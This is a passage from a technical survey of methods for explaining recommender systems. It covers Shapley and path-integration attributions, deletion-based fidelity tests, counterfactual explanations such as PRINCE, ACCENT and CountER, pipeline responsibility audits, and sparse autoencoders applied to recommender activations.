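Together the films add 0.2 more than they do separately, perhaps because only the pair marks her as a fan of one director. The simplest method of attribution, leave-one-out, deletes a single film from the full history. Deleting *a* lowers the score by 0.5 and deleting *b* lowers it by 0.3. These drops add up to 0.8, more than the whole score, because both include the extra 0.2. *Shapley Value-driven Data Pruning for Recommender Systems* (2025) criticizes leave-one-out for ignoring such interactions and notes that it performs poorly in many real applications.

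Another method, LIME, fits a simple formula, called a local surrogate, to the model's behaviour around one user. The version for recommenders, LIME-RS, makes many copies of the user's history with random items missing and has the recommender score the target film for each copy. It then fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the real history. Each item's coefficient serves as its share of the credit.

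With two films there are only four possible copies. If they all count equally, the best-fitting linear formula gives 0.4 to *a* and 0.2 to *b*. If a copy loses half its weight for each missing film, the coefficients become 0.43 and 0.23. The recommender is the same in both cases, so the explanation depends partly on how the explainer weights the copies. Neither formula fits all four scores exactly, because a linear formula has no term for the combined effect of the two films. For a long history, LIME-RS can try only a tiny fraction of the possible copies, so two runs may produce different lists.

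Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the films are the players and the score is the payoff. In the notation of this example, the formula in *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (2009) gives item *i* this share:

share of *i* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

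Here *n* is the number of items in the history, |*S*| is the number of items in the set *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the history contains only those items. The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. The first bracket is the proportion of possible orders in which exactly the items in *S* come before *i*. The share is therefore the average amount that *i* adds to the score when the items enter the history one at a time, across all possible orders.

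Film *a* adds 0.3 if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.4. Film *b* adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its share is 0.2. The shares now add up to the total, 0.6. This is the only division that adds up to the total and also meets three other conditions: items that always add the same amount get equal shares, an item that never adds anything gets nothing, and when two scores are added together, each item's share of the combined score is the sum of its shares of the two.

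Shapley values are hard to calculate exactly because there are too many possible histories to try. In the public MovieLens 1M film ratings used by *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), the average user had about 95 films, which gives roughly 4 × 10²⁸ subsets. Researchers have to approximate, and their shortcuts can lose the properties that made Shapley values attractive. To work out what people's data is worth, *Valuating User Data in a Human-Centric Data Economy* (2019) grouped users with similar film ratings and calculated one Shapley value for each group. *A Plug-and-play Model-agnostic Embedding Enhancement Approach for Explainable Recommendation* (2025) changes the Shapley formula to account for relations among the items in a group.

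### Path integration and the choice of baseline

Barkan and colleagues introduced SPINRec, which follows the score along a path between two histories. It starts from a baseline, a different history that serves for comparison, and moves to the user's real history in small steps. Halfway along, a film that appears only in the real history counts as half watched. Nobody can have such a history, but the model's formulas accept fractions. At each step SPINRec measures how sensitive the score is to each item, and it gives item *i* this share:

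share of *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ) × the average of ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ along the path

In this formula, *f* is the score, *x*ᵢ is 1 if the user watched the item and 0 if not, and *z*ᵢ is the baseline's value for the same item. The derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ is the rate at which the score changes as *x*ᵢ changes. The shares add up to the difference between the user's score and the baseline's.

Suppose the example's scores come from the formula 0.3*a* + 0.1*b* + 0.2*ab* − 0.1*c*, where *c* is a horror film that the user has not watched. Watching it would have lowered the score by 0.1. With an empty history as the baseline, path integration gives 0.4 to *a*, 0.2 to *b* and nothing to *c*. These results match the Shapley values, as they always do for formulas this simple, though not for neural networks in general.

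The baseline can also be another user who has watched *b* and *c* but not *a*, and whose score is 0. Film *a* then gets 0.5, *b* gets nothing because both users have watched it, and the absence of *c* gets 0.1. The shares still add up to 0.6. Both attributions are correct, but the first explains why the user's score is higher than that of someone with no history, and the second explains why it is higher than this other user's. A caption that credits film *a* does not show which comparison was used.

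Film *c* also shows why missing interactions make the baseline hard to choose. If the path begins at an empty history, an unwatched film has the value 0 along the whole path and can never receive credit. Yet recommenders do use absences as evidence, although their meaning may be unclear. A person who has watched 200 films and no horror may dislike the genre or may never have come across a good horror film. An empty history is also very different from most of the histories on which the model trained.

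SPINRec uses histories sampled from real users as baselines instead of an empty history. It computes an attribution for each baseline and keeps the one that scores best on a chosen measure of fidelity. In one experiment that varied the number of samples, the gains levelled off at about ten.

### Testing an explanation by deletion

*Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing* (2025) reports that only a few studies of recommender systems assess the quality of their explanations, and that these often rely on users' opinions. Deleting items from a user's history provides a test that doesn't depend on opinion. If the items at the top of the list produced the recommendation, removing them should weaken it.

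*Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022), an early proposal for such a test, addresses a side effect of deleting items from a user's data. Recommenders usually leave out items the user has already seen, so a deleted item can be recommended again. If a tester deletes four films, all four might return at the top of the list and push the target from first place to fifth, even if its score hasn't changed.

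Barkan and colleagues used several measures:

| What the tester does | What she measures | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the named items | Whether the target stays in the top 5, 10 or 20 | It drops out |
| Deletes the named items | New score ÷ original score | Lower |
| Deletes the named items | 1 ÷ log₂(1 + new rank), which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for third | Lower |
| Keeps only the named items | New score ÷ original score | Higher |

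Researchers first borrowed the deletion procedure from computer vision, where it hides parts of a picture. They deleted a fixed percentage of the user's history at each step, starting with the items that the explainer rated highest, and averaged the results across all steps. Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues (2025) identified three faults in this method in *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations*. Their co-author Noam Koenigstein of Tel Aviv University also worked on the older measures and on SPINRec.

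One fault of the older measures is that they mix items that support a recommendation with items that count against it. In the example, deleting the horror film from a viewer's history would raise the score, but this does not show whether the explainer picked the right supporting items. The measures also average over the entire history, so an explainer could do well by putting the 50th to 90th items in a sensible order, though a caption has room for only the first two or three. The last fault is that they delete a percentage of the items. Pictures in a test usually have the same number of pixels, but histories vary in length, so deleting 10% removes two items for one user and fifty for another. Baklanov and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of the strongest supporting items and leave out those that count against the recommendation.

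The change makes explanations look much weaker. Barkan and colleagues tested SPINRec on MovieLens with matrix factorization, the Netflix contest method that fits a list of numbers to each user and film. On the older measure, the recommended film was still in the top five at 41% of the deletion steps. When they deleted only the two films that SPINRec rated highest, the recommended film stayed in the top five for 97.5% of users, and when they deleted the top four, it stayed there for 91.1%.

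They compared SPINRec with nine other methods on data from MovieLens, Yahoo! Music and Pinterest. Besides matrix factorization, they explained a variational autoencoder, which compresses a history and reconstructs it with scores for new items, and neural collaborative filtering, which combines matrix factorization with a neural network. The target was always the user's top recommendation. Some of the results after deleting four items were as follows:

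| Share of users whose top recommendation stayed in the top five | MovieLens, matrix factorization | MovieLens, autoencoder | Yahoo!, matrix factorization | Yahoo!, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINRec | 91.1% | 68.7% | 45.8% | 49.8% |
| Path integration without sampled baselines | 91.6% | 77.0% | 49.2% | 57.1% |
| Most similar items in the history | 94.5% | 90.6% | 58.6% | 67.1% |
| LIME-RS | 94.8% | 93.8% | 62.2% | 79.1% |
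| SHAP4Rec, a Shapley approximation | 99.4% | 97.8% | 75.4% | 80.4% |

SPINRec had the best or equal-best result in nearly every comparison. Its lead over plain path integration was small for matrix factorization and larger for the autoencoder, which fits the explanation that complex models make more use of absent items. But SPINRec also makes several attempts at each explanation and keeps the one that scores best on a fidelity measure, and the paper's evaluation uses measures of the same kind. This is legitimate, since the test uses the real recommender's responses, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from realistic baselines and how much from the extra attempts.

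SHAP4Rec did worst in all four columns, despite the theory behind Shapley values. It uses clustering and sampling because the exact calculation is impossible. DeepSHAP, which uses a different approximation, did far better, so the problem seems to be SHAP4Rec's approximation rather than the idea of averaging over orders.

The list of similar items explains a recommendation by its neighbours, even though the model does not use neighbours. It was more faithful than SHAP4Rec but clearly less faithful than SPINRec. In *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations*, Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke (2026) listed the films closest to the target in an embedding from matrix factorization, then deleted them one by one from the user's profile until the target fell ten places. They compared this with their improved version of LXR, a neural network trained to find influential items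 in a history. When the recommender was itself matrix factorization, the list needed 12 deletions on average for MovieLens and LXR needed 18. When the recommender was an autoencoder, the list needed 33 and LXR needed 12. A neighbour explanation can therefore be quite faithful if it uses the recommender's own measure of similarity.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether explainers distinguish important items from unimportant ones. For matrix factorization, they deleted items in order from most to least credited, then in reverse. LIME-RS did so clearly on MovieLens, where the recommended film stayed in the top three at 15% of the steps when the most credited films went first and at 60% when the least credited did. On a set of Amazon fashion purchases, the figures were 14.7% and 15.0%. The average user there had only five or six purchases, so deleting almost any of them pushed the recommended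 item out of the top three. The gap was somewhat wider for LXR, at 11.6% and 18.1%.

Keeping only the named items can produce stranger results. When Barkan and colleagues gave the autoencoder just the two MovieLens films that SPINRec rated highest, the target's score rose to an average of 3.6 times the original. That ratio can't be the films' share of the credit, because a share can't exceed 100%. A history of two films is unlike the histories the model usually receives, which makes the resulting scores hard to interpret.

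The same problem affects deletion tests in other fields. *F-Fidelity* (2024) created deliberately worse versions of good explainers for images, time series and text, then tested which fidelity measures ranked the versions correctly. Its own measure did significantly better than earlier ones. A low fidelity score may therefore result from a flawed measure as well as from a poor explanation.

### Correlated items and missing considerations

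When items are similar, it is ambiguous how much each contributed to a recommendation. Suppose the score is 0.6 if a user has watched either or both of two *Star Wars* films, and 0 if she has watched neither. Leave-one-out gives each film 0, because removing one leaves the score unchanged. The Shapley formula gives each 0.3. A user who read "0.3" as the effect of deleting one film would be wrong, since the score drops only if she deletes both.

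This also happens with real data. Varasteh and colleagues used their embedding list and their version of LXR to choose which items to delete, and compared the items it took to push a recommendation down ten places. On the Yahoo! data with the autoencoder, it took an average of 10 items with the embedding list and 7 with the LXR list. The overlap between the two sets of items was only 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical and agreement near the top counts for more. Across all their datasets and models, the overlap ranged from 0.16 to 0.36. Two captions could therefore give mostly different films as the reason for the same recommendation and both pass the deletion test, so the test doesn't justify presenting either set of films as *the* reason.

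Some recommendations may have no reason in the user's history. Varasteh and colleagues suggest that a system may recommend a very popular item whatever the user has done. Suppose a film scores 0.55 for an empty history and 0.6 for a user's actual history. The films in that history add only 0.05 to the score, but an app that shows each film's share of that 0.05 as a percentage will still display a list that adds up to 100%. The caption "because nearly everyone watches this" would be more faithful.

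Attribution also does not reveal the ranking weights or the training objective. The experiments described here explain a single score from a research model, whereas a social media feed may add up several predictions and then apply filters. In the earlier example, a bread recipe reached the top of a feed where a reply counts five times as much as a like. Suppose the user's past replies to the recipe's author raised the predicted chance of a reply by 0.02, and the cooking accounts she follows raised the predicted chance of a like by 0.03. The replies then contributed 0.10 to the post's score and the follows 0.03. With equal weights, the contributions would have been 0.02 and 0.03, and the caption would have named the cooking accounts instead. Neither caption includes the weight that decided between them, or the engineers' decision to train the model to predict replies.

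## What would have had to be different for the recommendation to change?

An attribution gives every item in a user's history a share of the credit for a recommendation. A counterfactual explanation instead names a smallest set of changes after which the recommender would have put another item first. If *H* is the user's history and top(*H*) is the item that the recommender ranks first given that history, the explanation is

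the smallest set *E* of actions in *H* for which top(*H* without *E*) ≠ top(*H*)

Suppose a recommender scores a thriller, A, 0.20 higher than a comedy, B. The user has watched two thrillers, which add 0.15 and 0.10 to A's lead, and one comedy, which subtracts 0.05.

| Actions removed | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| First thriller | 0.05 |
| Second thriller | 0.10 |
| Comedy | 0.25 |
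| Both thrillers | −0.05 |
| All three | 0 |

Removing either thriller alone leaves A ahead. Removing both puts B ahead by 0.05, so the explanation is "If you had not watched these two thrillers, we would have recommended B." Removing the comedy as well produces a tie, so removing more films isn't always more effective.

### Removing the user's actions

*PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) shows how to find a smallest set exactly for one family of recommenders. These recommenders store users, items, reviews and categories as points in a network, and score items higher the more often a random walk visits them. The walk starts at the user and follows links at random, with a 15% chance at each step of jumping back to the user.

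To find out what put A ahead of B, the PRINCE algorithm takes these steps:

1. Cut the links from the user to everything she has acted on, then calculate how A and B would score for a walk starting from each of those things.
2. Subtract B's score from A's and multiply the result by the weight of the user's link. This is the action's contribution to A's lead.
3. Remove actions, largest contribution first, until the remaining contributions add up to less than zero.
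4. Repeat with other items in place of B, and keep the smallest set.

PRINCE doesn't have to try every subset of the user's actions, because removing an action only takes away its contribution to the scores and multiplies A's and B's scores by the same number. The multiplication can't change which item is ahead, so removing the actions with the largest contributions first always gives a smallest set.

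In tests on samples of users, PRINCE's explanations averaged 3.4 actions for Amazon and 1.7 for Goodreads. A simpler method, which removed the actions that contributed most to A's score, needed 4.6 and 2.2. That method can waste removals on actions that raise B's score as much as A's. For one Amazon user, PRINCE explained the recommendation of a baby stroller with a single action, a high rating for a nursery storage unit, while the simpler method named five actions, including a review of men's hair paste.

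Ghazimatin and colleagues also showed 500 crowd workers two kinds of explanation, one based on a user's own actions and one that traced a path through other users. About 70% found the first kind more useful. The gap was smaller in a second study, where different explanations of the first kind averaged 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 3 and those of the second kind averaged 1.78. The workers had to imagine that the purchases were their own, so this is weak evidence about real customers.

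Neural recommenders have no exact shortcut like this. In the models that Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, examined, a user's actions are part of the training data. To remove a film, one must therefore ask how the model would have turned out if it had never trained on that viewing. Retraining the model for every possible set would take far too long, so their method, ACCENT, estimates the result with an influence function:

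change in the parameters ≈ (1/*n*) × *C*⁻¹ × ∇*L*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and ∇*L* is the direction that would increase the model's error on the removed example fastest. *C* describes how the total error curves around the trained parameters. ACCENT uses the new parameters to estimate A's and B's scores. From those scores, it estimates how much the film contributed to A's lead. It then removes films in order, as PRINCE does, until the estimated lead is gone.

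Tran and colleagues checked the explanations for 452 MovieLens users by retraining the models without the named films. The replacement that ACCENT had predicted came first for 82% of users with a recommender that used relations between films, but for only 57% with neural collaborative filtering. ACCENT assumes that removing an action affects only a few parameters, and it sometimes overestimates the combined effect of several films and stops searching too early. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* similarly warned that this kind of search may produce smaller sets but more errors.

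Tran and colleagues suggest retraining the model once at the end and removing more films if the prediction proves wrong. This would make each explanation trustworthy, but a platform could hardly retrain its model every time a user asked why she saw a post.

### Changing the item

Tan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation*, left the user's history alone and changed the recommended item. Their method, CountER, looks for the smallest loss of quality that would have pushed a product out of the user's top recommendations. They give the example of a phone whose score is the sum of three products:

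| Feature | How much the user cares | Quality of the phone | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 4 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Battery | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Price | 3 | 3 | 9 |

CountER names the battery as the reason for the recommendation, because lowering its quality from 3 to 2.1 is enough for the phone to lose the recommendation. A method that looks for the best match would name the screen, which contributes most. But the screen can't be what put the phone ahead, because it is the worst screen of all the phones on offer.

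The example also shows a weakness in CountER. Because the user cares most about batteries, lowering the battery's quality by one point takes 5 points off the phone's score, more than the same change to any other feature. CountER would therefore give the same answer for any phone whose battery quality could be lowered enough, even if competing phones had better batteries. The problem may be less serious in the method's actual tests, which used a neural network, where the effect of a change can vary between products.

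To find the changes, CountER minimizes

Σδ² + *γ* Σ|δ| + *λ* × max(0, *α* + *s* − *s*₆)

Each δ is the change to one feature. The first term keeps the changes small and the second limits how many there are. In the last term, *s* is the product's new score and *s*₆ is the score of the item in sixth place, so this term adds a penalty until the product falls out of the top five by a margin of *α*. The constants *γ* and *λ* set the balance between the terms. A penalty doesn't guarantee that the product drops out, so Tan and colleagues check each result afterwards.

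On data from Yelp and four Amazon categories, CountER found explanations for 86% to 100% of recommendations, with an average of 2.8 features each. For electronics, deleting the named features from every product removed the recommended product from the top five 97% of the time, compared with 59% for the best earlier method. But the features that the model relied on were often not the ones that buyers liked, and CountER was hardly better than earlier methods at naming what buyers went on to praise in their reviews. On a measure that combines precision and recall, a version limited to one feature that the user had mentioned before scored 28%, and the best earlier method scored 27%.

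Yu (2025), in *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations*, argues that methods of this kind often give factually inaccurate explanations because they measure a change against an aggregated score used as the cut-off for recommendation. Yu's alternative explains why one particular item ranked above another. *Why This, Not That?* (2026) also compares two items, using the user's history to explain their order. For example, a recommender puts *Alien* above *Braveheart* for an invented user, and removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the history reverses the order. Other science fiction films in the history, such as *Apollo 13* and *Mission to Mars*, had much less influence, so the caption "because you like science fiction" would have been too broad.

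Researchers have also started to test the older methods under the same conditions. Nguyen and colleagues compared eleven explainers, including PRINCE and ACCENT, on six recommenders. They found that the trade-off between changing a recommendation reliably and keeping the explanation short varied with the method and the test. Several methods for network-based recommenders had trouble with large networks.

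Long explanations remain a problem for the newer methods. Varasteh and colleagues found that in most of their tests, most users would have had to lose more than five items from their profiles. They expect explanations that long to be hard to follow, although nobody has yet asked users. However, their ten-place criterion was stricter than PRINCE's, which only requires an item to lose first place. Explanations were shorter for less popular items.

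A language model can turn a list of films into a more readable reason. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) gives the model the removed items and a sample of the user's other items, then has it write the explanation. For *Alien*, it might write that the user likes dark, strange films. The removal test supports the claim that the recommendation depended on the three films, but not the claim that their darkness mattered, which would need a separate test.

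### Several answers, and impossible changes

A recommendation can have several smallest sets. Suppose the user in the first example had also watched a third thriller, worth 0.10, and a second comedy, worth −0.10. A's lead would still be 0.20, but removing the first thriller together with either of the other two thrillers would now put B ahead. Ghazimatin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that it doesn't matter for their purpose. One pair is enough if the user only wants a different recommendation, but neither pair gives all the reasons for the original one.

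The answer also depends on which items may replace the recommended one. On the Amazon data, PRINCE's explanations averaged 5.1 actions when the replacement had to come from the original top three, but only 1.8 when it could come from the top twenty. A user who saw the longer explanation might think the recommendation was better supported, when only the explainer's settings differed.

"If you had not watched this film" can mean that the trained model receives a history without the film, or that the model never trained on the viewing. These two readings can give different results, and neither fully describes what would have happened if the user had watched something else that evening. The film may have led the recommender to suggest others that the user then watched, and those stay in the history when an explainer removes the original film.

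Some changes would alter the recommendation but are implausible. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) considers explanations that change a user's rating of a film. A small change could reflect her mood that day, but a much larger one may seem less useful because she would never have given that rating. The paper therefore looks for changes that could plausibly have happened. Such an explanation may also show that the system had little reason to prefer one film to the other, if a slightly lower rating would have changed the recommendation.

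Users can't act on some other explanations. A shopper can't make a phone's battery worse, for example, and would have no reason to. CountER's answer may still help her understand the recommendation or help an engineer find a fault.

### What a user could do

Recourse is what someone could do to get a different result. PRINCE changes only the user's own actions because, as Ghazimatin and colleagues point out, she has no control over the rest of the network. She can act on such an explanation only if the platform lets her delete those actions and the recommender then ignores them. If the recommender's model has already trained on them, deleting them from her history may have little effect until the company retrains the model.

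Even when deletion works, the user may not want the result. If the Amazon customer had not rated the storage unit, the system would have recommended a Google Chromecast, a device for watching videos on a television, instead of the stroller. That would not help a parent who wanted a different stroller. Deleting two thrillers that a user enjoyed could also change many recommendations she was happy with.

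Adding actions may be easier than deleting them. If the user in the first example watched another comedy worth −0.25, B would overtake A with both thrillers still in her history. Many methods omit this option. *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (2026), which looks for items to remove from the shared history of several people, explicitly assumes that removal is the only feasible action. In a group, removal may also mean asking one member to give up a favourite film for the benefit of the others.

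When a user wants to know why an item did *not* appear, the natural answer is often something she could add. Attolou and colleagues (2024) searched for links that a user could add or remove to bring a missing item into her recommendations. Such explanations come closer to what most people would call recourse, because they start from a result the user has chosen.

### Why an item reached few people

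Creators want to know how a recommender treats an item across all users. In *Why didn't more people see it?*, Varasteh and Burke (2026) defined an item's exposure as the share of users who had it in their top ten recommendations. They trained a second model to predict exposure from a few features of the item and of the users who received it. They tested it on three recommenders, with film data from MovieLens and music data from Last.fm, and the predictions accounted for 83% to 93% of the variation in exposure.

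The most important feature depended on the recommender. For neural collaborative filtering on the film data, it was how often the item appeared in the histories of people similar to those who received it. For a recommender trained to rank pairs of items, the most important feature on both datasets was popularity. A musician might therefore get a different answer from each platform, even with the same song and listeners.

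Varasteh and Burke list the features a creator could control as the release year and, for music, how energetic a track sounds and whether it has vocals. All of these had importance scores that rounded to zero. Only the platform could act on popularity and the other features, by changing its algorithm or reordering its lists. The researchers accept that their method shows creators the cause of a problem without giving them a way to fix it, but argue that it could still replace rumours about the algorithm with evidence.

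The high accuracy is questionable, however, because Varasteh and Burke calculated four of the features from the users who had received the item, and set them to zero if nobody had. A zero can therefore reveal that an item had no exposure, which is part of what the model is supposed to predict. They deny that this is circular, partly because some of the four features had little importance. But once one feature reveals the lack of exposure, the others can add little to the prediction, so their low importance doesn't rule out circularity.

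The finding about popularity is safer, because popularity doesn't depend on who received the item. Popularity alone explained 60% to 70% of the variation for two of the recommenders on Last.fm. A musician still can't learn from this how many more people would hear her song if it became more popular. Varasteh and Burke call their method descriptive, and a counterfactual answer would require changing the song's popularity and running the recommender again.

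### Which part of the system was responsible

An engineer can change the system itself. Large recommenders often retrieve candidates by several routes at once, such as one that fetches popular items and another that fetches items similar users liked. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that switching off one route at a time, the obvious test when a good item is missing, usually fails to identify the routes responsible.

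One recommender had nine routes, each returning up to 200 films. A merging step kept 200 candidates from the combined lists, and a ranking model chose the top ten. For one MovieLens user, *Mary Poppins* came 15th. Switching off SimpleX-I2I, a route that had not retrieved the film, didn't bring it into the top ten, and neither did switching off three other routes. Switching off all four moved it to sixth place, because SimpleX-I2I had been supporting competing films that kept *Mary Poppins* out of the 200 candidates.

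FunnelAudit counts a control as responsible if changing it would reverse the outcome, perhaps after other changes that leave the outcome as it was. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed, the degree of responsibility is

1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

SimpleX-I2I needed three other changes, so its score is 1/4. By the same rule, each thriller in the first example would score 1/2, because removing it puts B ahead only once the other thriller has been removed. The comedy would score 0. If the history included a third thriller, all three would score 1/2, so the rule avoids an arbitrary choice between pairs.

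Before an audit begins, the reviewers record which item they are asking about, which controls they may change and how, who owns each control, and which later stages must run again. Switching off a route, for example, changes what the merging step and the ranking model receive, so both must run again. Li and colleagues could switch off any route and, in one version of the system, bypass a rule that limited how many items each route supplied. They ran all 512 or 1,024 combinations for each request.

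They tested three ways of merging the routes on film ratings, beauty product reviews and purchases from an online shop. Each of the 258,809 cases concerned an item that the user later liked, reviewed or bought. By switching one control at a time, they found only 0.4% to 7.5% of the instances in which a control was responsible for an outcome.

Those figures may understate how well the simple test works in practice. The average responsibility score was between 0.15 and 0.27, and a score of 0.2 means a control matters only after four other changes. An engineer repairing a fault could reasonably ignore causes that remote.

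The audit was also less informative about missing items than about displayed ones. Every displayed item had at least one responsible control, which is inevitable because switching off all the routes leaves nothing to show. But 90% to 98% of missing items stayed out of the top ten under every permitted combination. Li and colleagues never changed the ranking model, so in these cases they could rule out the routes and the quota rule but couldn't identify the cause.

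Comparing merging methods gives some of the best evidence that similar outputs can have different reasons. In just 0.3% to 2.4% of cases, replacing one method with another changed whether the item appeared. But when an item was missing under both methods, the sets of routes responsible differed by 21% to 54%, where 0% means identical sets and 100% means no overlap.

These were research systems built from public data, and the approach would be hard to apply to a large platform. Each additional control doubles the number of combinations, so 30 controls would require more than a billion runs per request.

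Li and colleagues separate causal responsibility from moral and legal responsibility. The audit's record names the control and its owner and includes the two runs that show the control's effect, but reviewers decide questions of intent, blame, liability and remedy. This separation is needed in cases like that of *Mary Poppins*, where SimpleX-I2I helped keep the film out by supplying other films it predicted the user would like. Retrieval routes are meant to do this, so the owner need not have done anything wrong.

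## Can the inside of a learned recommender be read, or can it state its own reasons?

An engineer who has ruled out the retrieval routes still has to find out why the ranking model gave an item its score. Deleting films from a user's history shows which of them affected the score, but not what the model treated them as having in common. That information may be found in the model's activations, the numbers it calculates between receiving a history and producing scores. Some newer recommenders can also generate text, which might include the reasons for their recommendations.

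### Splitting activations into features

A recommender may compress a user's whole history into 64 numbers. People have far more than 64 tastes, so each number helps represent many tastes and usually has no single meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts these numbers into a much longer list of features, only a few of which should be active at once. Researchers hope each feature will then stand for one thing.

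Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, applied the technique to recommenders that read a history in order and predict the next item. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on MovieLens film ratings and on music listening records. The models learned only from who chose what, without titles or genres. The researchers used 60% of the training users for the recommender, then ran the other 40% through it and recorded the 64 activations after its first layer. The autoencoder turned each set of activations, *x*, into 2,048 features, *h*, and back into 64 numbers, *x̂*:

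*h* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*) and *x̂* = *W′h* + *b′*

Training adjusts *W*, *W′*, *b* and *b′* to minimize

Σ(*x* − *x̂*)² + *λ* Σ*h*

The sum of squares is the reconstruction loss, which measures how badly the autoencoder reproduces the activations. The penalty *λ* Σ*h* grows with every active feature, so training pushes features toward zero if they contribute little. A larger *λ* leaves fewer features active but loses more information. To see how much the lost information mattered, Klenitskiy and colleagues put the reconstructed activations back into the recommender and counted how often the user's next film appeared in its top ten.

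| *λ* | Average number of active features | Variation in the activations reproduced | Next film in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | – | – | 17.4% |
| 0.1 | 102 | 96% | 17.2% |
| 0.2 | 29 | 85% | 16.8% |
| 0.3 | 9 | 68% | 15.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 6% | 8.3% |

They chose 0.1, which hardly affected the recommendations but left 102 features active, more than the 64 numbers the autoencoder started with. Each feature may be easier to read than one of those numbers, but 102 are too many to list in a caption. At 0.3 only nine remain, and the recommender finds the next film about a tenth less often, so the nine features leave out something it was using.

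In *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fixed the number of active features in advance. Their method, RecSAE, keeps the eight most active of 1,024 features and sets the others to zero. The reconstruction loss can't train a feature that never reaches the top eight, so an extra term trains such features to reproduce whatever the active ones leave out. RecSAE takes as input the numbers that represent a user just before the recommender compares them with the candidate items, so the recommender doesn't have to be a transformer. Wang and colleagues tested the method on four different recommenders, with data about groceries, films, music and local businesses.

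An autoencoder can reproduce a recommender's activations closely and still change its recommendations, because even a tiny error can reverse the order of two items with nearly equal scores. A larger error that raises every score equally leaves the order unchanged. In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues therefore train their autoencoder with an objective that accounts for the recommender's predictions, so that its features preserve how users and items match.

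### Naming the features

The autoencoder's features have no labels, so someone has to find out what each one represents. MovieLens lists the genres of its films, and Klenitskiy and colleagues looked for the feature whose activation correlated most strongly with each genre. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best feature reached 0.71 for horror and 0.64 for science fiction, but only 0.32 for drama and 0.29 for crime. The average over 19 genres was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best of the original activations. The features had more chances to match a genre because there were 2,048 of them and only 64 original activations, although the average barely changed above 256 features.

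Some features matched categories that were not among the genres, such as Japanese animation, non-English-language films and films from the 1980s. One responded to *Star Wars* films in general, while others responded only to *Episode I* or only to *Episode IV*. If a user has watched *Episode IV*, both "you like *Star Wars*" and "you watched *Episode IV*" could describe an active feature, and the autoencoder provides no basis for choosing between them. Splitting a category across several features can also make it harder to find. In the music data, one of the original activations matched pop better than any feature did, because each feature covered only part of that broad genre.

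RecSAE labels features without a list of genres. Wang and colleagues showed a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, five of the cases in which a feature was most active and asked it to summarize in a sentence what the feature responds to. They then gave the model that sentence and ten new cases, five with strong activation and five with none, and asked it to predict which ones activated the feature. A label passed if at least eight of the ten predictions were right.

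Most labels failed. For SASRec, a transformer recommender, 157 of 1,004 distinct labels passed on the grocery data. When Wang and colleagues labelled the recommender's original 64 numbers in the same way, 10 passed. Both rates are just under 16%, so here the autoencoder supplied many more readable features without making a typical one more readable. Across all the recommenders and datasets, between 9% and 23% of RecSAE's labels passed. For two of the four recommenders, the reported film and music results are identical, which looks like a copying error. Tossing a coin for each case would pass about 5% of labels, so some successes may be luck. Human experts gave an average relevance score of 3.89 out of 4, but they rated only labels that had passed.

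### Testing whether a feature matters

A feature can match a genre perfectly without affecting the recommendations, since later layers may not use it. To test whether a feature has an effect, Klenitskiy and colleagues set it to a chosen value, converted the features back into activations and ran the rest of the recommender on them. For a user whose list was mainly action films and thrillers, setting the science fiction feature to 2 added several science fiction films, and setting it to 5 made the whole list science fiction. For another user, whose list was full of science fiction, setting the feature to 0 removed some of these films, and setting it to −2, a value the autoencoder can never produce, removed them all.

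They repeated the test for all test users with five genre features, varying each from −10 to 10. As a feature increased, its genre's share of the recommendations rose steadily from almost nothing to a very high level. Changing a feature also affected related genres. Raising the fantasy feature brought in more adventure films, and raising the children's feature reduced drama, thrillers and crime. Between −2 and 2, the accuracy of the recommendations usually fell by less than 10%, but values beyond 5 could reduce it severely.

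These results are good evidence that the features influence the ranking, but weaker evidence that the autoencoder found the units in which the recommender works. Klenitskiy and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognize each genre from the activations, then pushed the activations in the direction it learned. This worked about as well as adjusting the autoencoder's features for science fiction, action and fantasy, better for children's films and worse for westerns. Several directions can therefore steer the same recommender. Steering is also useful in itself. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) pursues it for collaborative filtering, and *Opening the Black Box* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that track an item's popularity, then adjusts them to reduce bias towards popular items.

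To explain one recommendation, an engineer needs a more modest change than setting a feature to 5, a value higher than most real users ever reach. She can set the feature to zero for one user and see whether the item keeps its place. The arithmetic is simple if the recommender multiplies the user's numbers by the item's and adds up the results. The score then splits exactly into a contribution from each active feature, a fixed part, and a remainder that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Suppose a bread recipe beats a cake recipe as follows:

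| Part of the score | Bread recipe | Cake recipe |
|---|---|---|
| "Baking" feature | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| "Short videos" feature | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Fixed part | 0.05 | 0.05 |
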